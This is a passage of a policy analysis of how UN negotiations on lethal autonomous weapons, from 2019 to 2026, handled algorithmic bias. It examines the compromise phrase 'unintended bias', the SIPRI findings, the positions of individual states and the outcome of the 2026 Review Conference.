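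The example also poses a problem for those who want to name social bias. An engineer could turn A into B by cutting the errors on men from 40 to 21 and letting those on women rise from 2 to 21. The errors would then be equal, but the system would still wrongly flag 42 civilians. Lowering the men's error rate to the women's would cut the mistakes from 42 to 4. A clause on gender bias should require this second remedy, but one that required only equal treatment would allow the first.

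### People whom the amendment leaves out

Attacking wounded or surrendering fighters violates distinction, even though they are not civilians. At a workshop in February 2025, SIPRI asked experts to consider an imaginary loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area until it finds a target. It had learned to hold fire when it detected a person with both arms raised. Several participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures. Surrender is also rare, so training data contain few examples of it. A system with this bias could attack someone who had surrendered. The American amendment would not apply to that person, or to military medics, whom IHL also protects.

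The amendment on unintended bias also does not clearly cover bystanders whom a system fails to detect. A weapon that attacks a truck has not identified or selected the unnoticed person beside it, so the harm to that person is incidental. For the next paragraph, on automation bias, the same delegation proposed broader wording about the risk of "harm to civilians and civilian objects", much like that of the Draft articles. Using this phrase in both paragraphs would cover the bystander. Referring to all persons protected by IHL would also cover the surrendering fighter and would still tie the paragraph to existing law.

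### How far the existing duties go

SIPRI's report is the most direct test of the compliance argument. It draws on the literature, five interviews and the workshop, where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. It can therefore show how the law would apply to biased systems, but not how often such systems cause harm. Germany, a sponsor of the 2024 paper on bias, funded the work.

The report supports the claim that bias is a compliance matter. Failing to notice civilians can distort a judgement about proportionality, and acting on a biased output without checking it can breach the duty to take precautions. Negligence may be enough even if nobody intended the harm, so IHL can apply to a bias that a system's makers never noticed, provided that they or the users should have foreseen it.

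The claim that existing duties are sufficient is weaker. No rule of IHL mentions bias, and states have not said how much checking the duty of care requires. The nearest rule is the prohibition of "adverse distinction", which forbids discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar criteria. It certainly protects prisoners and others in a party's power, but whether it also applies to choosing targets is unsettled. If it does, it could prohibit system A but not system B solely because A treats people unequally, unless the state using A had an objective and reasonable justification for the difference. The United States and its co-sponsors could then no longer say that only the number of civilians harmed matters under IHL.

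SIPRI recommends that states spell out what IHL requires them to do about bias, including how they should test for it. It does not propose a new prohibition. Most of the experts it consulted would go further and limit the use of AI-enabled autonomous weapons to attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots. Bruun and Bo also warn that collecting better data, so that a system represents a local population well, may require more surveillance of that population.

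A weapons review can also become outdated, because a data set that was representative before a war may not remain so. SIPRI cites research in which the share of people with disabilities rose from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during conflict. A system approved before the war could therefore become worse at recognising civilians even if its code stayed the same.

The GGE's draft tried to address part of this by requiring another review when a modification substantially affects how a system selects targets. Russia wanted to delete that provision as superfluous. The United States proposed either deleting it or limiting it to changes that could affect when the weapon may lawfully be used. It is unclear whether retraining that moved errors from women to men would meet that test.

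Italy called explainability "necessary to mitigate unintended biases", but the same states had reservations about requiring it. Russia said it did not know what the term would mean in practice, and the American redraft left it out. Their case against a separate rule on social bias depends on reviewers and commanders finding the bias under existing duties, yet these states resisted provisions that would make it easier to find.

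## Unintended bias: the compromise wording in UN texts, 2019 to 2026

Both camps could accept the phrase "unintended bias" because neither had to give up its view of the problem. Governments that want gender and race named can read "bias" as covering both, while those that care only about compliance with international humanitarian law can read it as a technical fault that misdirects force. The word "unintended" also addresses a concern of the United States, which regards some bias as deliberate and militarily useful.

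The phrase "unintended bias" does not specify who is at risk, so a state that fixes a detector's poor performance in snow has followed the wording as fully as one that compares errors on men and women.

The paragraph on unintended bias also does not cover discrimination that a designer builds in on purpose. Other rules cover the most blatant cases. The GGE's December 2025 draft would prohibit the use of LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, and a system that attacks every man of fighting age among civilians is unlikely to comply. But a system that requires less evidence of a rifle before attacking a man than before attacking a woman might still be allowed, because an army could use it lawfully where there are no civilians. If the designer chose the lower threshold deliberately, the paragraph on unintended bias would not apply either.

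The word "unintended" is harder to apply once a test has revealed the bias. Suppose a contractor trains a system without thinking about sex, a test shows that it wrongly flags civilian men far more often than civilian women, and an army that knows this fields it anyway. The bias is still unintended if the word means that nobody wanted it, but not if it means that nobody knew about it. The first meaning makes more sense, because under the second the recommendation would stop applying as soon as somebody found the problem.

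### From the guiding principles to the rolling text

The eleven guiding principles that the GGE agreed in 2019 do not contain the word "bias". One of them calls for risk assessment and mitigation in the design, development, testing and deployment of weapons. That principle is broad enough to include bias, but a state could follow it without checking for bias.

In 2021 the Chair's sentence on gender and racial bias failed to win consensus. UNIDIR found that the GGE's final documents of 2022 and 2023 did not mention gender bias. By March 2023 the United States and five allies were using "unintended bias" in their Draft articles, so this general phrase already had powerful sponsors when the Chair began the rolling text in 2024.

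According to Reaching Critical Will, he issued versions on 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. UNODA lists two more, dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026. Delegations to the GGE on LAWS had reached provisional consensus on the December version, under which states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias". This includes "bias in data sets". The document does not contain the words "gender" or "race".

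The opening line of that part of the text weakens the sentence further, because it introduces a list of things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". On its face, that puts reducing bias outside the law, whereas Ukraine later argued that reducing bias is part of the precautions armed forces already owe to civilians. Stop Killer Robots wanted the whole list to become legally binding, so in March 2026 it asked the GGE to delete the phrase.

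In December a single "should" in the draft covered both legal reviews and measures against bias. By September 2026 the draft covered them in separate paragraphs, with "must" for legal reviews, which annoyed the United States and Turkey, and still "should" for bias. Treaties require many states to carry out legal reviews, but no treaty mentions measures against bias. Under the later wording, a reviewer who found a large difference in error rates between groups would have to complete the review, but would only be advised to act on the difference, unless it made the weapon unlawful.

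The other change added "artificial intelligence models" to the paragraph, alongside data sets. The American amendment refers to these words as already in the text. They probably entered with the June version, since the Chair did not list them among the changes he explained in September. The addition was an improvement, because a clause limited to data sets would not cover a model that had learned the fighting-age rule from accurate records.

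### What states told the Secretary-General

The General Assembly's 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the challenges that LAWS raise and on the role people should play in the use of force. The request did not single out bias or gender, but governments could raise bias in their replies without anyone else's consent. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), contains individual replies from 43 states, including the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, Canada, Mexico, Austria and Germany. Two groups of states also replied jointly.

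The Secretary-General's summary of the replies goes further than any text the GGE has come close to agreeing. It records concern that algorithmic bias "exacerbated existing power imbalances", disproportionately affected marginalised groups and "led to collateral harm to women and children in conflict zones". These words summarise what governments wrote, since the campaigners' submissions are in a separate annex. The summary does not name the states that shared the concern or give their number.

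The passage does not mention race, though "marginalized groups" presumably includes racial minorities. It also omits civilian men, whom the fighting-age rule puts in most danger. A clause modelled on it would name women and children but could still overlook these men, for whom the legal argument is strongest. "Gender" would be a better word than "women" because it covers errors that affect men as well as women.

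The passage appears under technological considerations, next to hacking and malfunctions, rather than under the legal or ethical headings. The remedies that follow are also technical, and include rigorous documentation of data sets, comprehensive testing and review of systems, and training people to recognise the problem. The summary's list of what an instrument might contain includes limits on targets, human approval and testing, among many other measures, but none specifically against bias. Several states wanted a gender perspective in the discussions, but this request concerns how the talks are held and need not lead to a rule about weapons.

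The same document records a counterargument that rarely comes up in the debate about bias. Autonomous weapons might avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by the operator's "moral, religious and ethical predisposition". A soldier may be prejudiced, and a machine does not get frightened or want revenge. But a machine that learned from a prejudiced soldier's decisions could repeat the prejudice. Judging whether machines do better would require comparing their error rates for each group of people with those of soldiers.

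In 2021 and 2022, Argentina joined papers that named gender and racial bias. In the part of its 2024 reply on regulation, it asked only that states avoid "the development of algorithmic biases", without naming gender or race.

A joint reply from 22 Ibero-American governments does not mention bias, although Costa Rica, Mexico, Panama and Peru, which were among the 22, had all raised gender or racial bias in Geneva. The reply consists of a communiqué that the governments' leaders had adopted in March 2023, calling for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. It does note that the UN's special rapporteurs on racism and on the rights of persons with disabilities had expressed concern about autonomy in weapons.

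The Secretary-General's own conclusions do not mention bias or gender either. He called for a treaty by 2026 and described the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that must not be crossed".

### Paragraphs 41 and 42 in September 2026

In the draft before the GGE's last session, paragraph 41 dealt with unintended bias and paragraph 42 with automation bias. India, which had opposed the Chair's sentence in 2021, now supported both paragraphs. India's delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that they contained "very important concepts of biases" and covered bias in algorithms, in data and in the way people interact with machines.

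This change is smaller than it looks. The 2021 sentence named gender and race, whereas the recommendation that India supported in 2026 named no group and listed three kinds of bias, all technical or psychological. India once wanted more discussion first, so accepting a paragraph on bias is a real concession, but it has not accepted that the paragraph should be about discrimination.

India's other comments that morning make its support harder to explain on legal grounds. It had reservations about requiring LAWS to be "explainable" and "traceable", partly because those terms do not come from IHL and have no common interpretation, which is also true of "bias". India more likely supported the paragraph because it requires so little.

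Turkey said it had no difficulty with the two paragraphs because "should" and "as much as possible" reflected "a continuing technical effort rather than an absolute guarantee". It added that measures against bias should not discourage work on AI models that keep functioning when an enemy jams their communications. Bias could do most harm in these weapons, because operators who have lost contact cannot correct a bad identification. Turkey's caveat would be reasonable if it only protected research, but it should not excuse such weapons from testing.

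Peru, which had supported naming gender and race in 2021, suggested a different qualifier, "to the extent feasible". The United States wanted to tie the paragraph to the risk of attacking civilians. Other states that had supported the 2021 sentence did not pursue the issue. The Philippines called the June draft "balanced and well-structured". Brazil listed the provisions it considered essential, including legal reviews, predictability and the investigation of incidents, but not bias.

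Stop Killer Robots named sexism, racism and ableism (discrimination against disabled people), but it also urged states to keep the two paragraphs as "a starting point for a deeper consideration" of the rules needed. It had reason to defend wording it thought inadequate, because the alternative in the talks was narrower wording or none.

### The adopted report and the Review Conference

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister announced the next day that 128 states had agreed, though the text was not yet public. The figure covers every party to the treaty, but under the consensus rule their agreement means only that none of them objected.

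The paragraphs on bias may not have survived the final days. When the Chair presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference, he described a "broad range of risk mitigation measures", the category that had included the bias paragraphs, but did not mention bias. Austria told the same meeting that the result was well below its expectations, "with important paragraphs deleted", and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It did not say which paragraphs had been deleted, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

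The paragraph numbers don't help, because they appear to have changed in the two days before the adoption. Legal reviews had been in paragraph 39, but in a statement hours before the adoption, Turkey referred to them as paragraph 37. It also listed paragraphs 41 and 42 among those containing "must". These were probably no longer the paragraphs on bias, which had used "should", and Turkey had been content with that wording.

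A United Nations transcript of 4 September shows that Turkey also put its reading of the report on record. In its view, the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require states to share source code or "training data sets". If other governments take the same position, outsiders will not be able to inspect a weapon's training data for bias. They could still learn a good deal if armed forces published test results for each group, which they can do without releasing training images.

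The report recommended that the Review Conference in November consider and endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Turkey, Russia, China and the United Kingdom welcomed or accepted the report. Austria wanted the next mandate to be for negotiating a protocol, and warned that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the issues the GGE had left open.

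The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November, and early accounts of its outcome differed. Switzerland, whose ambassador had presided, announced "a mandate to begin drafting an instrument" to regulate the use of LAWS. Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, described a minimal consensus and reported that states had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, which nearly 100 countries wanted. Both accounts appear in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). An agency report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), also said that states had opened a path towards an agreement.

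These accounts are compatible. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states agreed to work on an instrument but left open whether it would be binding. Swissinfo named the United States among the opponents of a binding mandate, while CNA named both the United States and Russia. Either country could have blocked a binding mandate alone under the consensus rule.

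Whether the text will be legally binding is undecided, and this affects the wording on bias. States that object to naming gender and race might tolerate it in a political declaration, because it would commit them to little. Under a treaty, a state that failed to reduce bias could be in breach, so governments would want to know how much bias counts as a failure. A treaty would therefore need a more exact term than "unintended bias", but cautious states would also have more reason to resist one.

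### Why the groups are missing

Pressure from military powers is one explanation for why the compromise wording does not name gender or race. It fits 2021 well, when India, Russia and the United States opposed a sentence that thirteen states supported. It also fits the end of the process, when the United States objected even to the general wording of paragraph 41. Austria's complaint about late changes by a few delegations suggests that a small number of governments strongly influenced the result.

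The other explanation is that consensus drafting removes specific terms whichever states take part. Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden were among the states that wanted the 2021 sentence reworded, and none of them is a great military power. The Ibero-American communiqué is better evidence, because none of the three main objectors took part in it. Its main purpose was to call for a treaty, yet its 22 governments still left out bias, even though many of them cared about it.

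The Secretary-General's summary, which no state could veto, named marginalised groups, women and children. This rough comparison suggests that such words stay out of GGE texts because states must agree on the wording, not because they lack interest. But it can't show whether the need for agreement or pressure from military powers is responsible, because military powers apply that pressure through the veto.

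A better test is whether states kept asking for the text to name gender or race. In March 2024 a group of states submitted a working paper on gender and racial bias. In 2026, when the wording was about to become final, only Egypt and Turkey submitted working papers of their own, according to UNODA's list, and neither had sponsored the 2024 paper. Brazil, Ireland and the Philippines had all backed the 2021 sentence, but they did not ask for gender or race to be named when they commented on the remaining paragraphs in September. Ireland said of a different set of disputed terms that what mattered was having the concepts in the text "so that our successors can carry them forward".

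Pressure from military powers therefore explains why the attempt to name gender and race failed in 2021 better than it explains why most supporters had stopped asking by 2026. By then they had other provisions to protect, above all human control and predictability, and they could accept the phrase "unintended bias". They may have stopped asking because they expected a refusal, in which case the earlier pressure still had an effect. But most of them also chose to put their effort into other provisions.
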